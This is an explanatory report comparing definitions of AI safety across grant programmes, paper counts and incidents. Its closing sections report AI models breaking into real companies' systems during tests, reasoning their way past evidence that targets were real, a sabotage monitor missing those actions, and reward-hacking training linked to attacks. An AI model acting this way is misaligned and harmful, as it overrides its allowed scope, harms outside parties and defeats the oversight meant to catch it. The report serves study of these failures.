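Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the research agenda behind the call, uses "goal" to mean whatever a system reliably steers towards in different situations, whether or not the system has anything like an intention. Its examples of misalignment in products already on sale include exploiting flaws in a training objective and flattering users, as when a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan. Schmidt Sciences therefore shares Open Philanthropy's interest in misalignment but includes much less severe cases.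 It also wants research on groups of AI agents, and cites the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on how such groups can fail.

The agenda ends with a list of work that Schmidt Sciences will not consider under this call, including policy and governance, watermarks that identify AI-made content, filters on what goes into and out of a model, and bias research "not tied to the questions in the agenda". This wording does not exclude all bias research. One of the agenda's central questions concerns models that learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. For example, a hiring program might learn to favour people who resemble past employees because, in its training data, they were usually the people who got the job. A proposal to study how that proxy forms could well qualify, but one to count how many women the program had wrongly rejected probably would not.

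An exclusion doesn't always mean the funder thinks the work falls outside AI safety. Schmidt Sciences excludes projects that deal only with interpretability because it has a separate programme for them. It also excludes tests of dangerous abilities that require a security clearance, which most university researchers don't have.

Schmidt Sciences gives reviewers six considerations, the first of which is whether a proposal engages with the agenda. Reviewers also look for a plausible argument that success would reduce risks from the most advanced AI. They judge each proposal as a whole, so nobody can calculate how much a poor fit would hurt an excellent scientist's chances, but applicants know they need to show how their work fits.

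### Three funds at one British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has run three grant programmes, and each one implies a different definition of safety.

The oldest funding programme covered here is for "systemic AI safety", which the UK government announced in May 2024 in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* defines it as understanding and reducing the broader risks to society from the use of AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". This definition is broader than that of "systemic safety" in the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues.

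*Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), a guide for applicants, uses the example of misinformation to explain the boundary of systemic AI safety. The programme would fund research into ways for people to recognise trustworthy material when AI output is often unreliable, but not research into training a model to make fewer false statements. Much of the work that Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences want to fund would not qualify because its aim is to change or understand the model.

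The guide's examples cover ten sectors, including schools, courts, insurance, transport and the water supply. Some concern retraining workers, unfair pricing and emergency services that reinforce social bias. The institute was less interested in very advanced abilities that might take much longer than two to five years to arrive, whereas one of Open Philanthropy's two motivations centred on them. The systemic programme comes closest to the all-harms definition, though it favours harms that affect a whole sector or society.

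The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* first offered small grants of up to £200,000 per project, and the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* later announced 20 awards. These could total no more than £4 million, less than half the sum the government had announced.

The second programme, the Challenge Fund, opened on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the institute changed its name. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, the fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems including cyber attacks, misuse and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. These subjects are close to the security definition, but the fund also covers failures of AI in hospitals, financial markets and energy grids.

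The third and largest programme is the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the aim as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. This is the closest of the institute's three programmes to the loss-of-control definition.

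The Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped the shortlisted applicants "sharpen their theory of change", or their explanation of how the research would lead to the intended result. Sixty projects won grants.

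One winning project shows how much can depend on that explanation. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford work on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The new one follows a known probability distribution, which might make the outcome easier to predict and influence. The team will test whether this helps steer training towards aligned solutions, and whether a technical change can speed up training and improve the model's performance. If only the second part works, a safety fund will have helped to pay for a faster way to train AI.

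That risk is worth taking if predictable training is as useful for alignment as the team hopes. But a company could fund much the same experiments to improve its products, so the project's place in AI safety depends heavily on the part about steering.

### Governance, forecasting and cooperation

Coefficient Giving has used a wider definition when the applicants were not engineers. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, was for projects to reduce "catastrophic risks from advanced AI". This wording is much closer to the catastrophe definition than the technical call was. The request covered policy, law (including liability and antitrust), international coordination (including better cooperation between important states) and research on strategy. Coefficient Giving offered funding for training programmes and organisations' running costs as well as for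 research.

A single call for proposals is a poor guide to everything a funder thinks AI safety includes. Open Philanthropy, for example, told applicants whose work did not fit its technical call to consider its governance call, or another on measuring what AI systems can do.

A funder can also narrow the range of work it supports without changing its definition. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on forecasting and sound reasoning invited work on using AI to improve human decisions. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues had recommended similar tools in 2021. Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026 and announced later that month that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of these projects than planned.

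Other funders start from how power is distributed. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* requests proposals for ways to help AI systems coordinate with one another and with people without giving all the power to one model, company or government. A perfectly aligned system could still fall short of this aim if a single company controlled it.

### One proposal and three calls

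Suppose a team wants to prevent a repeat of the false intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. It proposes software that links every claim in an AI-written report to the original evidence and shows how confident the AI system is. To test the software, retired naval officers would take part in a simulated crisis and decide whether to board a ship. Half would see the links and half would see an ordinary report. The team would count how often each group ordered a boarding because of a false claim. The project would cost £180,000. (The proposal is invented, and all three calls have closed.)

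The proposal would be hard to fund under Open Philanthropy's technical call. The chatbot in the real incident made a mistake and had no goal, so the project addresses neither motivation. The team could rewrite it around an AI adviser trained to slip false claims into its reports, and test whether the officers caught them. This would make it a study of human oversight, which Open Philanthropy wanted. But a system that makes an honest mistake may show low confidence, while a deceptive one could fake high confidence, so a safeguard that works in the new study might not be the best one for the problem that originally worried the team.

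The exercise with the officers would fit the British systemic programme better. The programme's guide includes questions about when people rely too much on AI in critical services and what backup measures they need. The exercise would also cost less than the £200,000 limit. Work on making the chatbot itself more accurate would not fit. Defence is not among the guide's ten sectors, although the institute welcomed ideas that were not on its list. A cautious team might replace the naval officers with coastguard controllers, since emergency services are on the list. The results would then be useful for rescues at sea but would show less about how officers behave when the other ship belongs to a nuclear power.

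For the governance call, the team could spend less on software and instead design a procedure for two navies to check a claim about a ship's cargo before anyone boards. This would suit a funder that wants states to cooperate. Reviewers might ask whether an ordinary chatbot's error counts as a catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and how often a wrongful boarding would lead to war. The team would need convincing answers to both, and the *Yinhe* affair of 1993 would not help because it ended without fighting.

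Each version drops part of the original problem, in which a chatbot's mistake passed through a badly checked report into a military decision. To study the whole sequence, the team might need grants from two funders and would have to persuade each that the half funded by the other was worth doing.

### What a funding total includes

A figure for total spending on AI safety means little without a stated definition of the term. The table shows how the three programmes that announced an overall sum would count under three of the definitions.

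| Programme | Announced sum | Loss-of-control definition | Catastrophe definition | All-harms definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's technical call | About $40 million | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| British systemic grants | Up to £8.5 million | Mostly does not count | Partly counts | Counts |

The two British programmes alone total £27 million under the loss-of-control definition and £35.5 million under the all-harms definition. The gap would be far larger if the all-harms total included bias and privacy research that other agencies fund under other names.

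Adding up funding announcements can also give misleading totals. Schmidt Sciences helps to pay for the Alignment Project, so anyone who adds its entire AI budget to the £27 million will count some money twice. The £27 million also includes contributions from OpenAI and other partners, so it is not all British public money. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27 million as money that would be available through the fund, with a second round of grants to come, but the Alignment Project describes more than £27 million as already awarded in the first round. An analyst would need data on the individual grants to know what researchers had received.

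Grant calls don't include what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. Anyone who adds that spending to a funding total has to decide whether an engineer who stops a chatbot from insulting customers works on safety, and the answer again depends on how safety is defined.

### A study of the people who share the definition

Grants are only one way to spread an idea of safety. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how a community forms around AI safety, with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and how it sustains itself. They traced the community's central ideas to longtermism, the study of existential risk, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They analysed four of the community's activities: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting the future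 of AI, publishing research, and running prize competitions.

They found that these activities reinforce one another. Their example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. The student chooses a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. Forums and career advice bring people in, and the research gives them something to work on. As these people move into companies, universities and policy organisations, they take the community's idea of safety with them.

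Philanthropy sped this up. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, strengthened the community in 2022 by funding organisations, research and media. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some of the money bought computer science professors out of a term's teaching, and that they treated it as an ordinary grant without looking into the ideas behind it. She also kept meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who told her they liked the community but disagreed with some of its beliefs.

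Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that included the study, took a harsher view in the same interview. He described a deliberate effort to draw scientists and policy staff into one ideology, and said that nonprofits in the movement spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. But the example of Ahmed's professors suggests that funding can lead researchers to work on a problem without changing their beliefs. Even so, a professor who spends a term on a funder's problem adds to the literature on it.

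The study gives better evidence of how the community works than of whether it is unusual. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out parallel communities, including AI ethics researchers, whom people often contrast with the community they studied. AI ethics researchers have their own conferences, funders and shared beliefs, and a similar study of them might find much the same pattern.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to describe a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and could come to think too much alike. It proposes that researchers publish enough of their materials for outsiders to check their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own institutions, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths. For instance,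 a reviewer who knows little about the forums may be the most likely to ask why a proposal assumes that AI will develop goals of its own.

### Whether money or definitions come first

The loss-of-control definition seems to have come before most of the money. MIRI was working on the problem more than ten years before Elon Musk's donation in 2015, so the concern did not originate with Musk or Open Philanthropy. Funding could still have determined how many researchers adopted the concern and which versions of it they pursued.

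People in the field also influence how funders define AI safety. Open Philanthropy consulted technical advisers when it drew up its 21 areas, so people who knew the research helped decide what it would fund. A funder and the people in its field can easily come to share a definition that neither imposed on the other.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 was a rough test of what happens when a large funder disappears. Ahmed recalled asking her colleagues beforehand why their study would matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. By 2024, she said, the community was bigger than ever. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that FTX's money was holding the community together, because other wealthy funders remained and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX went bankrupt, which brought the subject much new attention.

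The British programmes are just as hard to interpret. The institute opened a fund for security research within three weeks of taking its new name. That timing is consistent with definitions determining funding, but officials presumably started planning the fund before the announcement, so a single earlier decision may explain both the name and the fund. The much larger Alignment Project followed that summer, with help from AI companies, although the word "security" in the institute's name did not require it.

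The Alignment Project could provide better evidence. It shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so someone could compare what the funded teams and the 41 unfunded teams published in the years before and after the decision. If the money drew people to alignment, the funded teams should move towards it and many of the others should go back to their old subjects. If the researchers already shared the definition, the unfunded teams should keep working on alignment with whatever money they could find. It would be fairest to compare teams that scored just above and just below the funding cutoff, because the best proposals may have come from the people already most committed to alignment.

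The institute could also compare applicants' first drafts with the versions they submitted after staff helped them. If only the introductions changed, the definition mostly affected how researchers described their work, but if the experiments changed too, it also affected what they planned to find out. The institute has published the list of winners, but a study of this kind would also need the losing proposals and the reviewers' scores.

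## How much safety research there is depends on the definition

Counting papers avoids some of the problems with adding up grants, but it still requires a rule for which papers concern safety. In recent counts, safety's share of AI research ranges from about 2% to about 12%.

### A broad count of all AI research

The largest count comes from ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory, which works with Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This includes research on robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs), bias, explaining a system's answers, alignment, and monitoring. If developers haven't stated what a system is for, ETO assumes they didn't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn.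 A lending program that illegally discriminates by race therefore fails at its intended function, and research to correct it counts as safety research.

ETO's definition, which it calls "broad by design", covers a wide range of topics but is strict about how directly AI must cause a harm. ETO says it would exclude, for example, an article on how large-scale use of AI might eventually destabilise certain types of government. Public policy research is less likely to count, even if it discusses AI safety, because it usually tries to change other people's incentives. Using AI to detect cyber intrusions doesn't count either, although Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues included it in their 2021 safety agenda.

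There are too many AI papers for people to read them all, so ETO trained a program to apply the definition. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as relevant to safety or not. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of these articles using the same written definition, and agreed with the staff 75% of the time. In a test against the human labels, about 73% of the articles the program selected were relevant, and it found about 80% of the relevant ones.

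The program may do worse on AI research as a whole. ETO took some of the labelled articles from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, but most AI papers have nothing to do with safety. If the program wrongly selected 1% of 1.8 million unrelated papers, it would add 18,000 papers to the total.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. ETO's Research Almanac, an online guide to research trends, now covers 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation with ETO's figures for AI articles with Chinese authors implies about 1.8 million AI articles worldwide, so safety's share would be about 3%.

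The rise from 2% to 3% may partly reflect changes in the data. Americans contributed to 30% of the articles in the earlier total, or about 13,500, which is more American articles than the Almanac now lists. Yet the Almanac shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which could explain the fall. Other revisions may also have changed the worldwide total.

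### A narrow count at three conferences

A classification published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. It does not include NeurIPS 2026. A language model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class is for research on misalignment and other dangers from the most advanced AI, so much of the work on bias and robustness in ETO's count falls outside it.

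The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety research. The share rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026.

Almost three quarters of the safety papers are about interpretability (657), alignment training (457), resistance to inputs designed to make models fail (298) or red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave (286). Only 26 papers concern policy and governance. Nine concern control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, and three concern biological risk.

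Those small numbers are weak evidence that few people work on these subjects. Governance researchers often write reports and law articles, which they have no reason to send to a machine learning conference. Some research on biological weapons is secret, and AI companies publish many of their test results in documents released with new models. The classification also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts.

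Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, applied a similar definition to 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including three on AI ethics. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 28 dealt with control, scheming, tests of dangerous abilities or biological risk. Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks used to make the public case for the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research. That is too strong, because many people work on interpretability or alignment training to prevent a catastrophe. A paper's abstract may not mention this purpose, which can determine whether the work counts under the Future of Life Institute's definition.

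The conference classification also recorded which safety organisations and funders were involved in the papers. Researchers credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, more than any other funder, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with ten and the Future of Life Institute with eight. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 involved a safety organisation or funder on the classification's list, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with available text in 2026.

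The 2019 figure is too small to support many conclusions on its own, and the search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations. Still, the listed organisations and funders produced or funded 30 times as many papers as before, but most of the growth came from elsewhere. One likely reason is that chatbots became important products, which gave ordinary machine learning researchers a reason to study how people get round the chatbots' safeguards. A count limited to papers from known safety organisations and their funders would now miss more than four fifths of the papers that count as safety research under this classification.

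### A review of 383 papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) focused more on what safety researchers study than on how many papers they write. They searched two large academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers on AI or machine learning that also contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which closed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers, including "Concrete Problems", added another 117. They then excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one very specific use, which left 383.

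The two researchers sorted these papers into eight types of risk. From most to least common, the types were noise and outliers, lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, lack of control enforcement, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks, changing conditions and undesirable behaviour. Noise includes mislabelled training data and corrupted images. Undesirable behaviour, the smallest group, includes the few papers directly about existential risk, as well as work on AI that resists correction.

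Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than preventing existential risk and belongs to the long tradition of making technology safe. They worry that treating existential risk as the whole field drives away researchers who doubt the danger, though they do not want people to stop studying it.

Their method made it likely that noise would come first. In statistics, a "robust" method is one that still works when the data are messy, so searching for the word brings in many papers about messy data. Suppose a team trains an image classifier to cope with blurred photographs. If they write in the introduction that society needs safe and reliable AI, their paper could pass every test for inclusion, even if nobody on the team thinks of the work as AI safety.

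Relying mainly on peer-reviewed work has a similar effect, since it misses much of the research on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this, and they recovered some of the missing work by following citations. The date of a review also matters, because about 91% of the safety papers in the conference classification appeared in 2024 or later. A new review of peer-reviewed research would therefore find far more work on advanced AI.

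The review is still good evidence against the claim that all serious safety research is about extinction, because it includes hundreds of peer-reviewed papers that give safety as a motive and deal with ordinary failures. But it doesn't show which kind of research is more common, because the search terms determined much of the mix of papers.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Silva tests most directly how much the definition matters, by comparing labels with those Roytburg and Miller gave the same papers. Roytburg and Miller had selected papers using lists of 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords, then checked them with a language model. They counted robustness and all research on explaining AI systems as safety. Of 1,882 papers they had classified as safety, only 27% met Silva's narrower definition. Silva classified most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. The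 two studies agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as ethics, so the boundaries of safety seem much less settled than those of ethics.

The definition also affects how fast the field appears to grow. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched papers from leading AI conferences for keywords and treated discrimination and factual errors as areas of safety. By their count, safety's share of papers rose from about 9% in 2022 to about 12% in 2025, an increase of about a third. In the narrower conference classification, it rose about sixfold over the same years, from 1.0% to 6.1%. The two studies cover somewhat different conferences, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

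| Count | What it searched | What it treats as safety | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2019–2024 | AI that works as intended with few direct side effects | About 56,000 | About 3% |
| Conference classification | Three machine learning conferences, 2019–2026 | Misalignment and other dangers from advanced AI | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading AI conferences, 2025 | Many harms, including discrimination and factual errors | Over 2,000 | About 12% |
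| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two academic databases, up to November 2023 | Papers that give safe AI as a motive | 383 | Not calculated |

The conference classification has a narrower definition than ETO's but gives a higher percentage, because the two divide by different totals. ETO divides by all the English-language AI research it can find, and says about 10% of this concerns medicine. A hospital's paper on using AI to spot tumours lowers safety's share in ETO's count, but the hospital would probably never have sent it to NeurIPS. The periods also differ, and the conference classification includes 2025 and 2026, when safety's share was highest.

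Counts with similar definitions agree more closely. For 2025, Silva's figure of 6.4% is close to the conference classification's 6.1%. Their agreement only modestly supports either figure, because both counts used language models from DeepSeek and covered many of the same conferences, so they could contain the same mistakes.

### Research on war

Almost no work on war and structural risk appears in any of these counts. In the earlier example of two rival states with mobile missile launchers, three researchers might want to make a war between them less likely. The first could improve targeting software so that it no longer mistakes lorries for launchers in bad weather. The second could study whether fast targeting would lead the other state to let its field commanders fire without approval from the capital. The third could design a hotline between the two governments.

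The first paper, which improves targeting, could count under ETO's definition because it helps a system do what its users intended. It is also the only one of the three that might make war more likely. The second concerns an indirect effect, like ETO's example about governments, and the third is policy research, so ETO's count would probably include only the first.

The conference classification would probably put the targeting paper under reliability, and the other two researchers are unlikely to submit their work to a machine learning conference. None of the classification's 17 safety subfields is about war, though a few relevant papers may be among the 45 on groups of AI agents, the 26 on governance or the eight on strategy and forecasting. The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh has no category for war either, and its search would miss a paper on AI and nuclear deterrence that used none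 of its three safety words.

Even research on stopping chatbots from inventing facts, the kind of error behind the false report about a Chinese ship, could fall outside safety. In the conference classification, a paper on this would normally go in a separate class for truthfulness. ETO would be more likely to count it as safety research.

Secrecy also hides some of the work. ETO warns in its *Documentation* for the Almanac that military researchers may never publish their findings, or even write them up, and that it has no way of knowing how much of this research exists.

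### Claims that safety is neglected

People often use these percentages to argue that safety needs more money. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were on safety. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

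Bengio and colleagues cited ETO's broad count as one source for their estimate that 1–3% of papers were about safety. The broad definition partly suited their proposals, which included reducing bias and making systems robust. But a reader could conclude that 1–3% of papers dealt with extreme risks. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning among the notable groups of research it found. If such subjects made up much of the total, the share devoted to extreme risks was smaller, and Bengio and colleagues had a stronger case than their figure suggested.

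Hendrycks and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 2% of papers at leading machine learning conferences were relevant to safety, and said that most of the rest focused on building more powerful AI more quickly. The conference classification gives a similar share for that year, 1.5%, but its figure for 2026 is more than five times as high, so the 2% estimate is now far too low for these conferences. The description of the other papers was also too simple, since some of them dealt with reliability or fairness.

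A low share of research isn't enough to establish neglect, because ten good papers might solve a small problem while 10,000 might make little progress on a hard one. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves said that people should take comfort from making the risks negligible, not from the proportion of researchers working on them. Counting papers also gives a minor improvement in red-teaming the same weight as a method that would keep a superintelligence under control.

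The counts do not show whether research on AI and war is neglected or sufficient, because they would be close to zero even if thousands of scholars were studying how AI affects deterrence. Measuring this research would require searching journals of international relations and security studies for terms such as "escalation" and "early warning", and asking defence ministries for what they are willing to disclose.

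## Where the definitions part, and the evidence

The five definitions often classify the same event differently. The table below applies them to a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, as Uber's did in 2018; a court's software that overestimates how likely one racial group is to reoffend; the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship; and the 2026 break-ins, in which AI models entered real companies' computer systems during tests.

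| Case | Loss-of-control definition | Catastrophe definition | All-harms definition | Engineering definition | Security definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car crash | Not included | Not included: too small | Included | Included: a typical case | Not included, unless an attacker caused it |
| Biased court software | Not included | Usually not included | Included | Not included under Guide 51, but included by Habli | Not included |
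| Chinese ship | Not included: no system escaped control | Included: it risked a war | Included | Included, if the error could foreseeably injure people | Unclear: national security was at stake, but nobody attacked |
| Break-ins by AI models | Included as a warning | Included as a warning | Included | Included: the barriers failed | Included: they were cyber attacks, though nobody ordered them |

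The catastrophe definition excludes the Uber crash, although it killed someone. It includes the ship incident, which hurt nobody, so it has to cover possible harm as well as actual harm, and people can argue at length about what could have happened.

It is also unclear whether many small harms can together count as a catastrophe. If biased software kept 50,000 defendants in jail for an extra month each, they would lose more than 4,000 years of freedom in total. That is a very large harm by most standards, but people who use the catastrophe definition usually have single disasters in mind.

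The all-harms definition includes every case, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini intended, with priorities left to be argued later. Only the break-ins fall under all five definitions, though for different reasons.

### Can uncontrolled AI be separated from cyber conflict?

In 2026, AI models attacked companies that nobody had meant them to attack, so some cyber attacks fall within AI safety even under the loss-of-control definition. That definition can still exclude a criminal who hacks a bank with an obedient AI model, which is the kind of crime that police and intelligence agencies already deal with.

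In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to outside systems without permission. All four happened in a common kind of cybersecurity test, in which a model has to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the first three incidents. The company then thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now found two forms of misalignment, which were biased reasoning, in which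 a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, or a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Researchers replayed the incident from several points and changed the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more readily admitted that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. This is fairly good evidence that the task had distorted the model's judgement.

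The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An unreleased research model decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet, later realised its mistake, and stopped at once. This may have been luck, since it stopped in only about 5.5% of replays of that moment. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

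Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. The incidents could meet the European code's definition of loss of control, since humans failed to direct the models reliably. They are far from meeting the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. They look like Deviations in Apollo Research's terms.

Other companies had similar problems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. With cases at four companies, it is hard to attribute the problem to one company's training methods.

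Anthropic believes that better isolation would have prevented its four incidents, which is the best argument for treating all this as ordinary computer security. The argument does not work for a further incident, which Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. Fortune (2026) reports that the targets were users of GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The institute, which had dropped "Safety" from its name the year before, called this the clearest real-world sign it had seen of risks from "autonomy and deception".

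In deliberate misuse, by contrast, the harmful aim comes from the user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber attacks, fraud and surveillance. In one case, Schuler reports, someone linked to Iran used Claude to gather information about American naval forces and research weaknesses in ships' communications equipment. The remedy is to watch users and cut off those who misuse the model. Nobody at Anthropic wanted Mythos 5 to attack a security company, so the remedy in that case includes changing how the company trains its models.

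The safeguards against misuse and misalignment overlap more than the causes do. Anthropic found that the filters it built to stop customers from hacking would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. A monitor designed to catch sabotage by the model would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The filters meant for criminals would therefore have worked better than the monitor meant for misaligned AI, but testers turn the filters off because they also block legitimate hacking exercises.

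Uncontrolled AI and cyber conflict can be distinguished by who intended the harm, but it would be a mistake for the people who work on each to ignore the other. A victim cannot easily tell the two apart, as Hugging Face found when an OpenAI model broke in.

More realistic experiments would show how much of the problem lies in the models. In Anthropic's simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and some models correctly identified the setting as a simulation. An outside assessment would also help, since Anthropic was assessing its own products. It has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

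### Does work on present, smaller harms help against larger ones?

People who favour the all-harms definition often say that small and large harms have common causes, so work on one helps with the other. The Future of Life Institute accepts this only where researchers have a coherent plan for getting from one to the other.

The best-known evidence is an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) on what they called "emergent misalignment". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers, describes the experiment. Betley and colleagues took language models that developers had already trained to behave well, and trained them further on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. When given general prompts, the models still wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also behaved in toxic and harmful ways on subjects unrelated to programming. The effect was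 strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Neither produced the effect, and the educational examples suggest that flawed code is not enough by itself to cause it. A natural explanation is that a model learns something about the character of an assistant who slips flaws into a stranger's program, which differs from that of a teacher who shows students a flaw.

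Anthropic found a similar link between cheating and hacking. It deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, such as passing a test without doing the work. It then put this version and eight ordinary Claude models through a simplified simulation of the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face. The version trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs (margin of error roughly 26% to 52%), while the ordinary models never did. The experiment links a common customer complaint, that models cheat on coding tasks, to a serious crime.

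Both experiments made a model worse, which doesn't prove that repairing a small fault makes a model better. Anthropic also has some evidence on repair. It trained two copies of a partly trained Mythos 5 and gave one of them more practice at tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model earned its reward by accepting failure. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 for biased reasoning in simulated dangerous situations, that copy later averaged 2.8, while the released model averaged 4.1. This is the right kind of experiment, although an AI system did the scoring and the situations were artificial.

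Other results in the same assessment are less encouraging. Mild biased reasoning, such as deciding that a rule didn't matter because the tests wouldn't check it, appeared in about 2.5% of training episodes for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1, but Opus 4.6 had some of the worst scores in the simulated dangerous situations and Mythos 5.1 had the best. Anthropic could therefore have learned very little about serious faults by counting mild ones. The company had also seen milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, but still got no warning from its checks before release.

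Fixing present annoyances can even make a model's alignment worse. Anthropic included early versions of some of these training tasks in one candidate for Mythos 5, but suspected that they made the model lazy. It left them out of a second candidate, which also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Employees found the second candidate much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor alignment.

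This evidence supports a connection between some harms. Insecure code, cheating and break-ins all involve a general-purpose model that learns habits and carries them into new situations. The court software in the table only produces a score, so it has no wider behaviour to corrupt. Correcting its bias would be well worth doing for the defendants' sake, but there is no reason to expect it to help anyone control a superintelligence.

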